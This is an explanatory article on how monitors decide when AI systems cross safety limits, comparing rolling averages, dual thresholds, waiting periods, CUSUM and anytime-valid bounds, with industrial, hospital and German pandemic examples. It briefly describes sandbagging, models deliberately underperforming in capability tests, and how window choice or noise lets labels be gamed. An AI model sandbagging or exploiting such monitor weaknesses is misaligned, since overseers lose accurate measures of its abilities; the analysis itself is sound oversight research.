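Suppose a developer's rule applies when AI "sustainably" makes research more than twice as fast. The table shows two possible averages of six invented quarterly estimates of the speed-up: 1.8, 2.3, 1.7, 2.4, 2.1 and 2.2.

| Quarter | Speed-up | Two-quarter average | Four-quarter average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | – | – |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.05 | – |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.00 | – |
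| 4 | 2.4 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.25 | 2.125 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.15 | 2.10 |

With a two-quarter average, the rule first applies in quarter 2. It stops applying in quarter 3, when the average is exactly 2, and applies again in quarter 4. With a four-quarter average, the rule first applies in quarter 4. If "sustainably" means three consecutive quarters above 2, the rule first applies in quarter 6.

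All three are reasonable readings of "sustained". Between the earliest and latest dates, research advances as much as it would have in 8.4 quarters (just over two years) at the old pace. A developer who chooses the window after seeing the estimates can therefore choose when the rule takes effect, even with accurate data and no intention to mislead.

The estimates would also be noisy. If each had a standard error of 0.3 and the errors were independent, a two-quarter average would have a standard error of 0.21 and a four-quarter average 0.15. An average of 2.05 would then be well within one standard error of the limit, so quarter 4 would be weak evidence of a true doubling even if everyone had agreed on the window beforehand.

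OpenAI's rule measures the time per generation, which adds a choice about how to average the speed-ups. Suppose one generation takes two weeks and the next takes eight, compared with 20 weeks each in 2024. The speed-ups are 10 and 2.5, and their average, 6.25, is above the required 5. But the two generations together took ten weeks instead of 40, so development was only four times as fast. The average is too high because it gives the short generation too much weight. Dividing the total old time by the total new time gives the actual pace.

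### Whether to average a capability at all

An average is suitable for measuring the pace of research because a single fast month may have an innocent explanation, such as a breakthrough that was already close. It is much less suitable for measuring an ability, which a single success can demonstrate. Someone who picks a lock after 49 failed attempts has shown that they can pick it.

In OpenAI's framework, the lagging indicator for self-improvement requires a lasting effect, but the Critical level for cyberattacks depends on whether a model *can* find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI also says that its tests should measure the full extent of a model's capabilities. If a model deliberately does worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging, one option in the framework is to use a cautious upper estimate of its ability.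 An ordinary average of the test results would underestimate that ability, because every deliberate failure would lower the average.

The case for the best result is strongest when someone can try repeatedly. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a certain kind of network in 2% of attempts, and its developer's limit is an average success rate of 5%. The agent is comfortably below the limit. But if an attacker can make 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

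$$1 - (1-0.02)^{200} \approx 98\%$$

An average would be more useful if the first failed attempt alerted the defenders and ended the attack, since the attacker's chance of success would then be close to 2%. Whether the average or the best result matters more therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and what happens when an attempt fails.

Rolling averages also discard evidence of ability. If an agent breaks into a test network on Monday and fails every day for the next week, the success drops out of a 7-day average even though the agent has not changed. A verified success should count for as long as the same model is in use. A new version needs new tests, and the earlier success is a reason to test for the same ability.

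The main objection is that a single success may be a mistake by the grader. Suppose an agent can't break into the network at all, but an automated judge wrongly marks 0.5% of its failures as successes. In 400 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is

$$1 - (1-0.005)^{400} \approx 87\%$$

A rule that relied on the best unverified result would nearly always credit this agent with an ability it doesn't have. More testing would make this worse, because each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. An average is less sensitive to such mistakes, since two false successes raise it by only half a percentage point. The judge's false flags in the SysAdmin tests showed that the objection is realistic.

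Human review, as used in those tests, can address this problem because false successes are few enough for people to examine each one. In the invented example, there would be about two in 400 attempts. If reviewers wrongly confirm one false success in 20, the chance that at least one remains falls from 87% to about 10%. Reviewers should also check whether the agent used the ability being tested. It may have found the answer in its training data, or a fault in the test may have left the network open.

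Inspecting the successful run is better than repeating the test. An agent with a true success rate of 2% has only a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 more attempts, so a developer who required a second success would usually dismiss a real ability as an error. Reviewers can study the record of the original run and replay the agent's commands on a clean copy of the network. If the commands work there, the agent has found a way in, even if it rarely does so.

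The best result still depends on how thoroughly the developer tested. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all of 50 attempts, but only a 2% chance of failing all of 200. A finding of "no verified success" therefore means little without the number of attempts. A developer can also decide to act when it cannot rule out that a model has the ability, even if no test has shown it.

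## Separate limits for entering and leaving a status, and waiting periods

EU law ends a large service's special status only after its average number of users has stayed below 45 million for a year, so a service near the limit doesn't gain and lose the status every six months. The operator of an AI monitor can similarly make a label change less often without changing how the average is calculated. The operator can require the average to cross a second limit, beyond the first, before the label changes back, or require the average to pass the limit several times in a row before the label changes.

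### How two limits steady the label

*Hysteresis* is a rule with one limit for entering a status and a different one for leaving it. For a safety label, the entry limit $L_{in}$ is higher than the exit limit $L_{out}$, and each day's status follows from the average and the previous day's status:

$$S_t = \begin{cases} \text{unsafe} & \text{if } A_t > L_{in} \\ \text{safe} & \text{if } A_t < L_{out} \\ S_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

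Engineers have used this rule in electronics since the 1930s, when the American inventor Otto Schmitt built it into a circuit now called the Schmitt trigger. The circuit turns a varying voltage into an output that is either high or low. The output goes high when the input rises above one threshold and goes low only when the input falls below a lower one, so a noisy signal between the two can't switch it back and forth.

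In industrial alarms, the gap between the limits is called a dead band. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes language-model agents that run a chemical plant, uses one for the plant's alarms. A high alarm starts when a reading reaches a threshold $L$ and clears only when the reading falls below $L-h$, where $h$ is the width of the dead band.

Suppose the operator of the invented agent keeps 5% as the entry limit for the 7-day average and sets the exit limit at 4%. If the agent's true rate is exactly 5%, the exit limit is 2.4 standard errors below it. By the flip formula, the average crosses the exit limit about three times a year, half of them downward. The label therefore turns safe only a little more than once a year, and it usually turns unsafe again within two weeks. The label flips two or three times a year instead of 63.

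The table compares the two rules at other true rates. The figures for two limits are approximations.

| True rate | Flips per year, one limit | Flips per year, two limits | Days labelled unsafe, one limit | Days labelled unsafe, two limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 40 | fewer than 1 | 83% | almost 100% |
| 5.0% | 63 | 2 to 3 | 50% | 97% |
| 4.5% | 27 | 11 | 10% | 50% |
| 4.2% | 8 | 5 | 2% | 9% |

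The second limit helps most with agents whose true rate is over 5%. Once an agent at 5.4% is labelled unsafe, its label almost never returns to safe. Agents within the 5% limit are mislabelled more than they would be with a single limit. The label of an agent at 4.2% flips less often, but each false unsafe period lasts longer, so the agent spends more than four times as many days with the wrong label. Labels now flip most often for agents midway between the two limits, and an agent at 4.5% is labelled unsafe half the time.

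### What the gap costs after a repair

Setting a lower limit for leaving unsafe status adds little delay after a thorough repair. If the true rate falls from 7% to 3%, the 7-day average needs six measurements to fall below 4%, compared with four to fall below 5%.

A modest repair can take far longer to show, even when it brings the true rate below the official limit of 5%. If the rate falls from 7% to 4.2%, a single limit restores the safe label after about five measurements. With an exit limit of 4%, the label stays unsafe until chance variation brings the average down from around 4.2% to the limit. This happens within eleven days of the repair in about half of cases, but takes more than four weeks in roughly one case in ten. The average wait is about a month for an agent repaired to 4.5%, and more than three months for one repaired to 4.8%.

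A longer window lengthens the wait if the limits stay the same. The 30-day average of an agent at 4.2% varies so little that it seldom falls below 4%. The label takes more than two months to recover in half of cases, and around half a year in about one case in ten.

A gap between the two limits can also prolong the effect of a single faulty reading. In the earlier example with one day at 12%, the label returned to "safe" after seven days. With an exit limit of 4%, it would stay "unsafe" for as long as the agent's daily readings stayed at 4.5%.

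### How wide to make the gap

Because the wait depends on the gap in standard errors, the operator should choose the gap in those units. Suppose a single limit would produce $N_0$ flips a year for an agent exactly at the entry limit, and the operator will accept $N$. Turning the flip formula round gives the gap:

$$L_{in} - L_{out} \approx SE(A_t)\,\sqrt{2\ln\frac{N_0}{N}}$$

For a 7-day window and one flip a year, the gap between the entry and exit limits is $\sqrt{2 \ln 63} \approx 2.9$ standard errors, or 1.2 percentage points, so the exit limit would be 3.8%. For a 30-day window, the gap is 2.6 standard errors, but each standard error is half as large, so an exit limit of about 4.5% is enough.

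The formula applies only to agents at the entry limit. With an exit limit of 3.8%, an agent in the middle of the gap still flips about nine times a year. To keep every agent to about three flips a year, the gap must be roughly four standard errors, which puts the exit limit for the 7-day average near 3.5%. An operator who finds that too strict can test more requests a day, which reduces the standard error and therefore the required gap.

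The standard error must also account for related test items. In the earlier example with such items, the standard error of the seven-day average is 0.69 percentage points, so the gap between 5% and 4% is only 1.4 standard errors wide.

### Waiting periods

With a *waiting period*, the status changes only if several consecutive readings pass the limit. Industrial engineers call this a delay timer. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) proposes one for software that predicts whether a business process will end badly. A basic alarm goes off as soon as the predicted probability is above a threshold, even if the probability drops back below it at the next event. The delayed alarm goes off only if the probability stays above the threshold for $\kappa$ events in a row, which should make it less sensitive to unstable predictions.

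Separate limits keep small movements from changing the label, however long they last. A waiting period filters out brief movements of any size. If changing the label required three high daily readings in a row, the single 12% day would not change it. But if the true rate jumped to 20%, the label would not change until the third day, even though a single 20% reading is enough to push a 7-day average over 5%.

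How much a waiting period proves depends on whether the readings share data. Two consecutive 7-day averages have six of their seven measurements in common, so a second average above the limit mostly repeats what the first one showed. Take an agent two standard errors below the limit, at about 4.2%:

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it by bad luck |
|---|---|
| One 7-day average above 5% | 2.3% |
| Two averages above 5% on consecutive days | 1.2% |
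| Two averages above 5% from separate weeks | 0.05% |

Requiring a second overlapping average only halves the chance of a mistake, while requiring a second separate week cuts it by a factor of 44. For an agent exactly at the limit, three consecutive overlapping averages are all above it 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for three separate readings.

An operator could therefore drop the rolling average and apply the waiting period to the daily measurements themselves. If each measurement is equally likely to fall on either side of the limit, a run of $n$ days on one particular side takes $2^{n+1}-2$ days to appear on average. In the next table, the operator requires runs of the same length to enter and to leave the unsafe status.

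| Consecutive days required | Flips per year at a true rate of 5% | Average measurements needed after a jump from 3% to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 26 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.2 |

A three-day waiting period compares well with the 7-day average, which flips 63 times a year and takes about four measurements to react to this jump. But waiting periods are slower to react to smaller changes. If the true rate rises only to 5.5%, the 7-day average still needs about six measurements, while a three-day waiting period takes between eight and nine on average and a five-day one about 26. A waiting period considers only whether each reading is over the limit, so a reading of 5.25% counts the same as one of 12%, and a single reading of 5% restarts the count.

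### What industrial and hospital alarms show

Engineers judge alarm rules by three quantities: how often the alarm is on when nothing is wrong, how often it is off during a fault, and how long it takes to start after a fault begins. In *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, Adnan, Izadi and Chen (2011) calculate these quantities for dead bands and delay timers. They assume that readings are independent, so their results apply to separate measurements but not to overlapping averages.

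For a dead band, let $p_1$ be the chance that a normal reading is above the raising limit and $p_2$ the chance that it is below the clearing limit. In the long run, the alarm is falsely on for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}$$

With a single limit, $p_1$ and $p_2$ add up to one and the share is $p_1$. A lower clearing limit makes $p_2$ smaller, so the share rises. By the same formula, missed alarms become rarer when the readings are faulty. A dead band therefore reduces flicker and missed faults but makes false alarms last longer, as in the example with the 7-day average.

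According to Adnan and colleagues' formula, a dead band delays the start of an alarm only if the engineer widens the band by raising the upper limit. If the upper limit stays the same, the alarm starts as early as before but continues after the fault is over. Adnan and colleagues leave out this condition when they say that dead bands delay alarms.

One simulation of delay timers uses normal readings with a mean of 0, faulty readings with a mean of 2, and an alarm limit of 0.67. With no waiting, the false alarm and missed alarm rates are both 25.26%. Requiring three consecutive readings to raise or clear the alarm lowers both rates to 6.37%, and requiring five lowers them to 1.01%. The average delay grows from 0.21 readings with no waiting to 2.89 with three required readings and 7.66 with five.

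These missed-alarm rates and delays are not quite consistent with each other. The delays fit the variance of 2 that the paper gives for faulty readings, but with that variance missed alarms would fall from about 17% to 0.1%. A missed-alarm rate of 25.26% implies a larger variance, which would make the longest delay about 11 readings. With either variance, each additional reading required adds more delay than the one before, because a single normal-looking reading during a fault restarts the count.

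Hospitals have found that even very short delays remove many alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reviews studies of devices that warn staff when a patient's readings leave a set range. In one intensive care unit, a 14-second delay cut false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. In a trauma unit that recorded 316,688 alarms for 6,701 patients in a year, a five-second delay would have removed 49%. According to the review, loosening the limit for blood oxygen instead could let more patients run short of oxygen. A device that measures constantly can take extra readings within seconds, but an AI operator who tests once a day must wait a whole day for each one.

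The two methods also work together. An industrial standard from the OPC Foundation allows both a dead band and separate delays for starting and ending an alarm. It also has a "ReAlarmTime", after which an alarm that is still active returns to its unacknowledged state as if it had just begun. An AI operator could use a similar timer to force a review of any agent that has been labelled unsafe for, say, a month, so that someone notices if its average is stuck between the two limits.

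### Germany's emergency brake

Under the "federal emergency brake", in force from 23 April to 30 June 2021, Germany used a waiting period on a 7-day figure to decide when millions of people had to stay at home at night. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2021), the German parliament's research service, the federal legislature introduced it because the states had not consistently applied a brake they had agreed with the federal government.

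The rule depended on the *incidence*, the number of new coronavirus infections per 100,000 residents in the past seven days. Restrictions began in a district two days after its third consecutive day with an incidence above 100. They included a curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and limits on private meetings. They ended two days after the fifth consecutive working day with an incidence below 100.

*Antrag auf abstrakte Normenkontrolle beim Bundesverfassungsgericht* (Brandner, Jacobi and colleagues, 2021), a motion against the law by members of the opposition party AfD, contains the law's full text. Sundays and public holidays neither counted towards the five days nor interrupted them. The law set further limits of 150 for shopping by appointment and 165 for closing schools, with the same waiting periods. The brake had no hysteresis, because the limits for entering and leaving were the same. Only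 the longer wait for leaving made the restrictions harder to end than to start.

Three days above 100 were limited evidence, because the three overlapping figures together covered only nine days of infections. Five working days below 100 covered eleven or twelve. Chance alone could also move the figure. In a district of 250,000 people, an incidence of 100 means 250 infections in a week. If infections were independent, that number would typically vary by about 16, or six points of incidence. Real infections come in clusters, so the number varies more.

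For example, the official gazette of North Rhine-Westphalia, a state in western Germany, lists 38 districts under the brake from 24 April, and one more from each of the next two days (MBl. NRW., 2021). The district of Soest was the first to leave, on 8 May. Its five working days must have ended on 6 May, and they took a full week because a Sunday and the May Day holiday did not count.

By 27 May only seven districts were still under the brake, according to an order from the state's health ministry, MAGS NRW (2021). All seven had been on the list since 24 April, so none had left and come back. This is only weak evidence for the waiting period, because infections were falling throughout the country and a rule without one might also have produced few reversals.

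Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´*, compared infections before and after the brake in all sixteen states. Growth had slowed unevenly from around Easter, and after 24 April infections fell steeply everywhere at a similar rate. In Hamburg, which had imposed a curfew three weeks earlier, the brake made no significant difference. The study had no comparison group of districts without restrictions, so it can't fully separate the brake's effect from the effects of other changes. It also didn't examine how often the rule changed a district's status.

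Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), rejected the complaints against the law. It accepted the incidence as a trigger because this measure gave the earliest warning of rising infections and was easy for the public to understand. It also found that the legislature had discretion to set the limit at 100. It added that the longer a law remains in force, the less the legislature may rely on its original, uncertain forecast if it could have obtained better evidence. AI operators could apply the same principle to their limits, which they often have to set before they have much data.

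### Equal readings, different labels

The main objection to hysteresis is that two systems with identical results can have different labels. Suppose two agents both have a true rate and a current average of 4.5%. If one has come down from 7% and the other has risen from 3%, the rule labels the first unsafe and the second safe. Each label would last about a month on average. A customer comparing the two agents would be misled, and the developer of the one labelled unsafe could reasonably call this unfair.

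One argument for hysteresis is that older results are also evidence. If true rates change slowly, an agent measured at 7% two weeks ago is more likely to be above 5% today than one that never measured that high, even if their latest averages agree. This argument is much weaker when a developer has replaced the faulty version, because the old readings then describe a different system. It also justifies using old readings only to the extent that they are still informative, whereas hysteresis can preserve a label for months after the readings that caused it have stopped being relevant.

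With separate limits, the label depends partly on a system's history, so two systems with the same average can have different labels. Some dependence on history is needed to avoid frequent flips, because people have to act on the label. One that flipped 63 times a year would be useless to a company that withdraws an agent whenever the label turns unsafe. The operator can reduce the unfairness by publishing the current average and the date of the last flip beside the label. A third label for averages between 4% and 5% would treat equal averages equally, but it would bring back the flips, now at two limits instead of one.

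The formula also can't classify a new agent whose first average is 4.5%, because the agent has no previous status. If new agents start as safe, a developer whose agent is rated unsafe at 4.5% has a reason to rename it and present it as new. Starting them as unsafe removes that incentive, but then every new agent must show a rate below 4% while established competitors can stay safe at 4.9%. A temporary "not yet rated" status avoids both problems if the operator sets a date for ending it and uses the single 5% limit for the first decision.

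Neither method can correct a biased test, and hysteresis can make a wrong label last longer. With the automated judge from the first section, an agent is measured at 5% when its true rate is about 3.4%. To be measured at 4%, it needs a true rate of about 2.3%. An agent with a true rate of 3% could therefore keep an unsafe label for a long time, although it is well within the official limit.

Waiting periods also don't correct a badly chosen limit. When the German law took effect, critics objected to the limit and the indicator, not the waiting periods, so waiting five days instead of three would not have answered them. DW's *German president approves national coronavirus rules* quotes the Green politician Janosch Dahmen, who wanted the brake to apply from an incidence of 50. Nicolai Savaskan, who ran the health department of a Berlin district, called the incidence "quite unspecific" as a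 signal. A patients' organisation wanted the rule to take account of vaccination among elderly people.

### Quick warnings and slow recovery

Many safety rules apply the dangerous status quickly and remove it slowly. The usual argument is that a missed danger does more harm than an unnecessary warning. If an agent can delete customers' data, a few days without the agent may do much less harm than a few days with a faulty version.

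If missing an unsafe system does more harm than flagging a safe one, that justifies a stricter limit, but the limit could be the same for entering and leaving the unsafe status. Making the status slower to leave needs a further reason, such as the disruption of withdrawing and restoring the agent or the chance that a repair will fail. Both reasons are common in practice. A developer may fix the examples that testers found without removing the underlying fault, and a few days of good results can't rule that out.

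Quick entry can label most healthy systems unsafe. Suppose the operator enters the unsafe status after a single day above 5% and leaves it only after five consecutive days at or below 5%. An agent with a true rate of 4.2% has a day above 5% about once every six days and then takes an average of nine days to leave the status. It would be labelled unsafe about 62% of the time.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. *RESCUE* (2026) examined monitors that watch AI models controlling robots and trigger an intervention when a task seems to be failing. For one model, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but the interventions would have done at least as much good as harm only with a false-alarm rate of at most 1.01%. The actual rate was 7.25%. For a second model, the limit was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Both monitors did more harm than good by this measure, even though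 a target of 5% false alarms had looked reasonable when the researchers chose the settings.

A slow exit from unsafe status can also give developers less reason to fix an agent quickly. If the label will stay for another month whatever they do, they gain little by fixing the agent today. Meanwhile, users may switch to an untested agent or learn to ignore the label, as Meta's engineers did with their alarms.

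Much of this conflict disappears if the operator runs more tests after a single bad day before changing the label. The operator could respond to any daily reading above 5% by testing another 1,600 new requests the same day, and change the label only if the second result is also above 5%. An agent at 4.2% would fail both tests on about 1% of days, compared with 18% for the first test alone, while an agent at 7% would almost always fail the second test after failing the first. For the agent at 4.2%, the extra tests would average about 280 requests a day. The second test provides separate evidence, as a waiting period does, but on the same day. However, a fault that affects the test software all day would spoil both results.

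## Detectors that accumulate evidence

Unlike waiting periods, some detectors add up the differences between each reading and an expected value. The best known is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

### How CUSUM works

The operator chooses a reference value $K$ somewhat above the system's normal level. Each measurement's excess over $K$ goes into a running total, and the total starts again from zero whenever it would become negative:

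$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + m_t - K)$$

The detector signals when $C_t$ exceeds a set threshold $H$. While the true rate is normal, most measurements are below $K$ and $C_t$ stays near zero. If the true rate rises, most measurements are above $K$ and $C_t$ grows, even if no single measurement looks unusual.

Suppose the invented agent normally acts harmfully on 4% of its 400 daily requests, or 16 a day, and its operator wants to detect a rise to 5%, or 20 a day. The standard error of one day's count is 3.9 actions, so the rise is about one standard error. The operator sets $K$ to 18 actions, halfway between the two rates, and $H$ to 19.6 actions, or five standard errors. In this constructed run, the true rate rises to 5% on day 5.

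| Day | Harmful actions | Difference from 18 | CUSUM | 7-day average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | −3 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 19 | +1 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 12 | −6 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 17 | −1 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 21 | +3 | 3 | – |
| 6 | 17 | −1 | 2 | – |
| 7 | 23 | +5 | 7 | 4.43% |
| 8 | 20 | +2 | 9 | 4.61% |
| 9 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 4.57% |
| 10 | 22 | +4 | 13 | 4.93% |
| 11 | 16 | −2 | 11 | 4.89% |
| 12 | 24 | +6 | 17 | 5.00% |
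| 13 | 19 | +1 | 18 | 5.07% |
| 14 | 21 | +3 | 21 | 5.00% |

The CUSUM signals on day 14, ten measurements after the rise. The 7-day label turns unsafe on day 13 and returns to safe on day 14. The CUSUM also estimates when the change happened. It was last at zero on day 4, so the rise probably began on day 5.

The halfway point comes from probability theory. If measurements are normally distributed with standard error $\sigma$, a reading $m$ is more likely under a raised mean $\mu_1$ than under the normal mean $\mu_0$ when it is above their midpoint. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities is

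$$\ln\frac{f_1(m)}{f_0(m)} = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(m - \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right)$$

When readings are independent, these logarithms add, so summing each reading's excess over the midpoint gives a running total of the evidence for a rise. Restarting the sum at zero prevents a long good record from cancelling the evidence of a recent change.

### How fast it is and how often it is wrong

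Statisticians compare detectors by their *average run length*, the average number of readings before a signal. A good detector has a long average run length while nothing has changed and a short one after a change. The table compares a CUSUM at a common setting with a *3-sigma chart*, which signals when a single reading is more than three standard errors from normal. The CUSUM has $K$ half a standard error from the normal level ($k=0.5$) and $H$ at five standard errors ($h=5$).

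| Size of the shift, in standard errors | 3-sigma chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard error about four times as fast as the 3-sigma chart and has fewer false alarms. The 3-sigma chart detects very large jumps faster, so operators often use both. These figures are for detectors that signal both rises and falls. If the operator watches only for rises, as in the example, false alarms are half as frequent, about one in 930 readings for the CUSUM.

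An operator can estimate the average run length for other settings with an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. For a CUSUM that watches in one direction, with a shift of $s$ standard errors, it is

$$ARL \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = s - k, \quad b = h + 1.166$$

and $b^2$ when $\Delta$ is zero.

A 30-day average can also serve as a change detector if the operator lowers its limit. For the agent at 4%, a limit of about 4.4% would give roughly as many false alarms as the CUSUM. By an approximate calculation, the average would then detect a shift of one standard error in about 14 readings, compared with 10 for the CUSUM, and a shift of two standard errors in about seven, compared with four. The average is somewhat quicker to detect a shift of half a standard error, because the CUSUM's reference value was chosen for a shift twice as large.

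The time to a false alarm can differ widely from the average run length. It roughly follows an exponential distribution, so a detector that averages one false alarm in 930 days still has about a one in three chance of raising one within the first year. Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2019) therefore consider more than the average run length in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection*.

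George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, among all detectors with the same average time to a false alarm, CUSUM has the shortest average delay in the worst case. The worst case is the combination of change date and earlier readings that makes that delay longest. The proof assumes that readings are independent, that the change is sudden and lasting, and that the operator knows the distribution of readings before and after it.

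AI operators rarely know either distribution. If they estimate the normal level from 14 days of tests, the estimate is typically off by 0.27 standard errors of a daily reading. An estimate that is too low by that amount reduces the average time between false alarms from 930 days to about 125, and one that is too low by half a standard error reduces it to 38 days. MarginLab's baseline has the same weakness.

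### Exponential weighting and the Page–Hinkley test

An *exponentially weighted average*, which dates from 1959, gives each new measurement a fixed weight $\lambda$ and reduces the weight of all earlier ones:

$$Z_t = \lambda\,m_t + (1-\lambda)\,Z_{t-1}$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, today's measurement has a weight of 25%, yesterday's 19% and that of two days ago 14%. This average has the same standard error as a 7-day rolling average and the same three-day lag during a steady rise.

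The weighted average has no exit effect, because old readings fade gradually. In the earlier example with one day at 12% among days at 4.5%, it rises to 6.4% and then falls a little each day. It stays above 5% for five days, compared with seven for the rolling average.

However, weighting alone does not make a label more stable. Consecutive values of the weighted average have a correlation of only 0.75, so the label of an agent exactly at the limit would flip about 84 times a year instead of 63. Engineers get good results from exponential weighting by using a smaller $\lambda$ and setting the alarm limit well away from the normal level. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a limit 2.8 standard errors of the average away from the normal level, false alarms occur about once every 500 readings, and a shift of one standard error takes about ten readings to detect. This performance is similar to that of CUSUM.

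The *Page–Hinkley test* is a CUSUM for cases in which the normal level is unknown. It replaces the fixed normal level with the mean of all readings since the detector last restarted. AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift* gives a version that watches for falling test scores:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + (\bar{x}_t - x_t - \delta), \qquad \text{alert if } M_t - \min(M) > \lambda$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's score, $\bar{x}_t$ is the running mean, $\delta$ is a small tolerance and $\lambda$ is now the alarm threshold. Subtracting the lowest total so far has the same effect as restarting at zero.

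The running mean makes the test easy to set up but less sensitive to small changes, because low scores gradually pull the mean down. For example, if the tolerance is one point, the threshold is 30 points, and a model's score falls by two points after 30 normal days, the total at first grows by almost one point a day. The growth slows as the mean falls, and after another 30 days the total stops growing at about 11 points. Without noise, the detector would never signal. It can miss a slow decline for the same reason.

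### Change and level

A detector that compares a system with its own past can't show whether the system is safe. It raises no alarm for the earlier agent, whose steady rate of 8% is far above the limit, but it does raise one when an agent worsens from 1% to 3%, which is still within the limit.

CUSUM can also monitor the level if the operator bases the reference value on the limit instead of the agent's normal rate. In the invented example, the limit of 5% corresponds to 20 harmful actions a day. Suppose the operator adds up the excess over 22 actions and signals when the total exceeds 22, which is again about five standard errors. Siegmund's approximation gives these averages, starting from a total of zero:

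| True rate | Average time to a signal |
|---|---|
| 5.0% | about two years |
| 5.4% | nearly two months |
| 7.0% | about 4 days |
| 8.0% | about 3 days |

The CUSUM detects a large violation about as quickly as the 7-day average, whose label turns unsafe about 30 times a year for an agent exactly at the limit. The CUSUM is slow to detect an agent at 5.4%, because measurements at that rate are usually below the reference value. The operator would also need a second sum, running in the opposite direction, to decide when the agent is safe again. This design assumes an agent is safe until the evidence shows otherwise, but an operator could assume the opposite.

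### Why a fresh significance test every day fails

Many monitoring tools run a significance test on each day's data and raise an alarm at p < 0.05. If the system hasn't changed and the daily tests are independent, this gives $365 \times 0.05 \approx 18$ false alarms a year and a 79% chance of at least one in the first 30 days. If the tests use overlapping averages, the expected number of false alarms is the same, but they come in clusters, as flips do.

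Repeatedly testing all the data collected so far also fails. With a p-value threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five equally spaced tests, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred, and it approaches 100% as testing continues.

A *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 365 daily tests, a result must be 3.8 standard errors from normal to count as a change, instead of 1.96. This prevents most false alarms, but real changes must be much larger to be detected, and the operator must decide in advance how many tests to run.

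In a workshop paper, *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms from five detectors in simulated daily monitoring. These detectors compare a model's new inputs with old ones. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) contrasts such detectors with those that track a model's errors and therefore need the correct answers. A detector that compares inputs could show that users have begun to send an AI agent different requests, but not that the agent has become more harmful.

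Singh drew a random batch of records each day for 30 days from a census dataset with 14 features, such as age, so every alarm was false. The *population stability index*, which is common in the credit industry, sorts a feature's values into ranges and compares the share $a_i$ of the new batch in each range with the share $e_i$ in the reference data:

$$PSI = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

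An index above 0.2 counted as an alarm. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm over five repetitions.

| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

The threshold stays at 0.2 whatever the sample size. When each feature's values are split into ten equally full ranges, chance alone gives an average index of about $9/n$ for $n$ records, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. With 50 records and 14 features, some features will be above 0.2 almost every day.

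Singh also ran three statistical tests with and without a Bonferroni correction. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show identical figures with and without it for all three tests at every sample size. Singh also gives the corrected level as 0.05/14 ≈ 0.007, which is actually about 0.0036. So the experiment is good evidence about the stability index at small sample sizes but doesn't show that the correction helped.

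The uncorrected tests had surprisingly few false alarms. A single test at p < 0.05 should give about 1.5 in 30 days, and 14 separate feature tests should give many more, but all three tests averaged 0.6 or fewer. For the test that examines each feature separately, the software may already have applied a correction in both versions. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, which documents the kind of software that Singh used, describes such corrections and warns that if the features are related, they can make the false-alarm rate lower than intended by a factor of up to the number of features.

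### Bounds that stay valid however often one looks

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when it is checked once, at a planned time. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the true value, so an operator can check the results every day, or after every request, and stop at any time.

This guarantee requires wider intervals. In one standard construction, the margin is about 3.0 standard errors at the sample size it was tuned for and larger at other sizes, compared with 1.96 for a single look. Matching the width of the single-look interval then takes about 2.4 times as much data.

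Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas used such bounds in 2022 to monitor the error rates of deployed models. The monitoring tool from the first section uses their method and raises a flag only once the lower bound for the error rate passes a threshold. In a small simulated example from MAPIE, the operator first tests the model on clean data and calculates an upper bound of 8.0% for its error rate. The alarm threshold is higher, at 13.0%, to allow for a tolerable decline in performance. The tool raised no flag on an unchanged stream of 800 cases, detected a sudden change shortly after it happened, and detected a gradual one later.

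Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a related method called testing by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets before each result that the system's risk is above the limit $\epsilon$. If $z_i$ is the loss on case $i$ (1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one) and $\lambda_i$ sets the size of the bet, the gambler's wealth is

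$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(z_i - \epsilon)\bigr)$$

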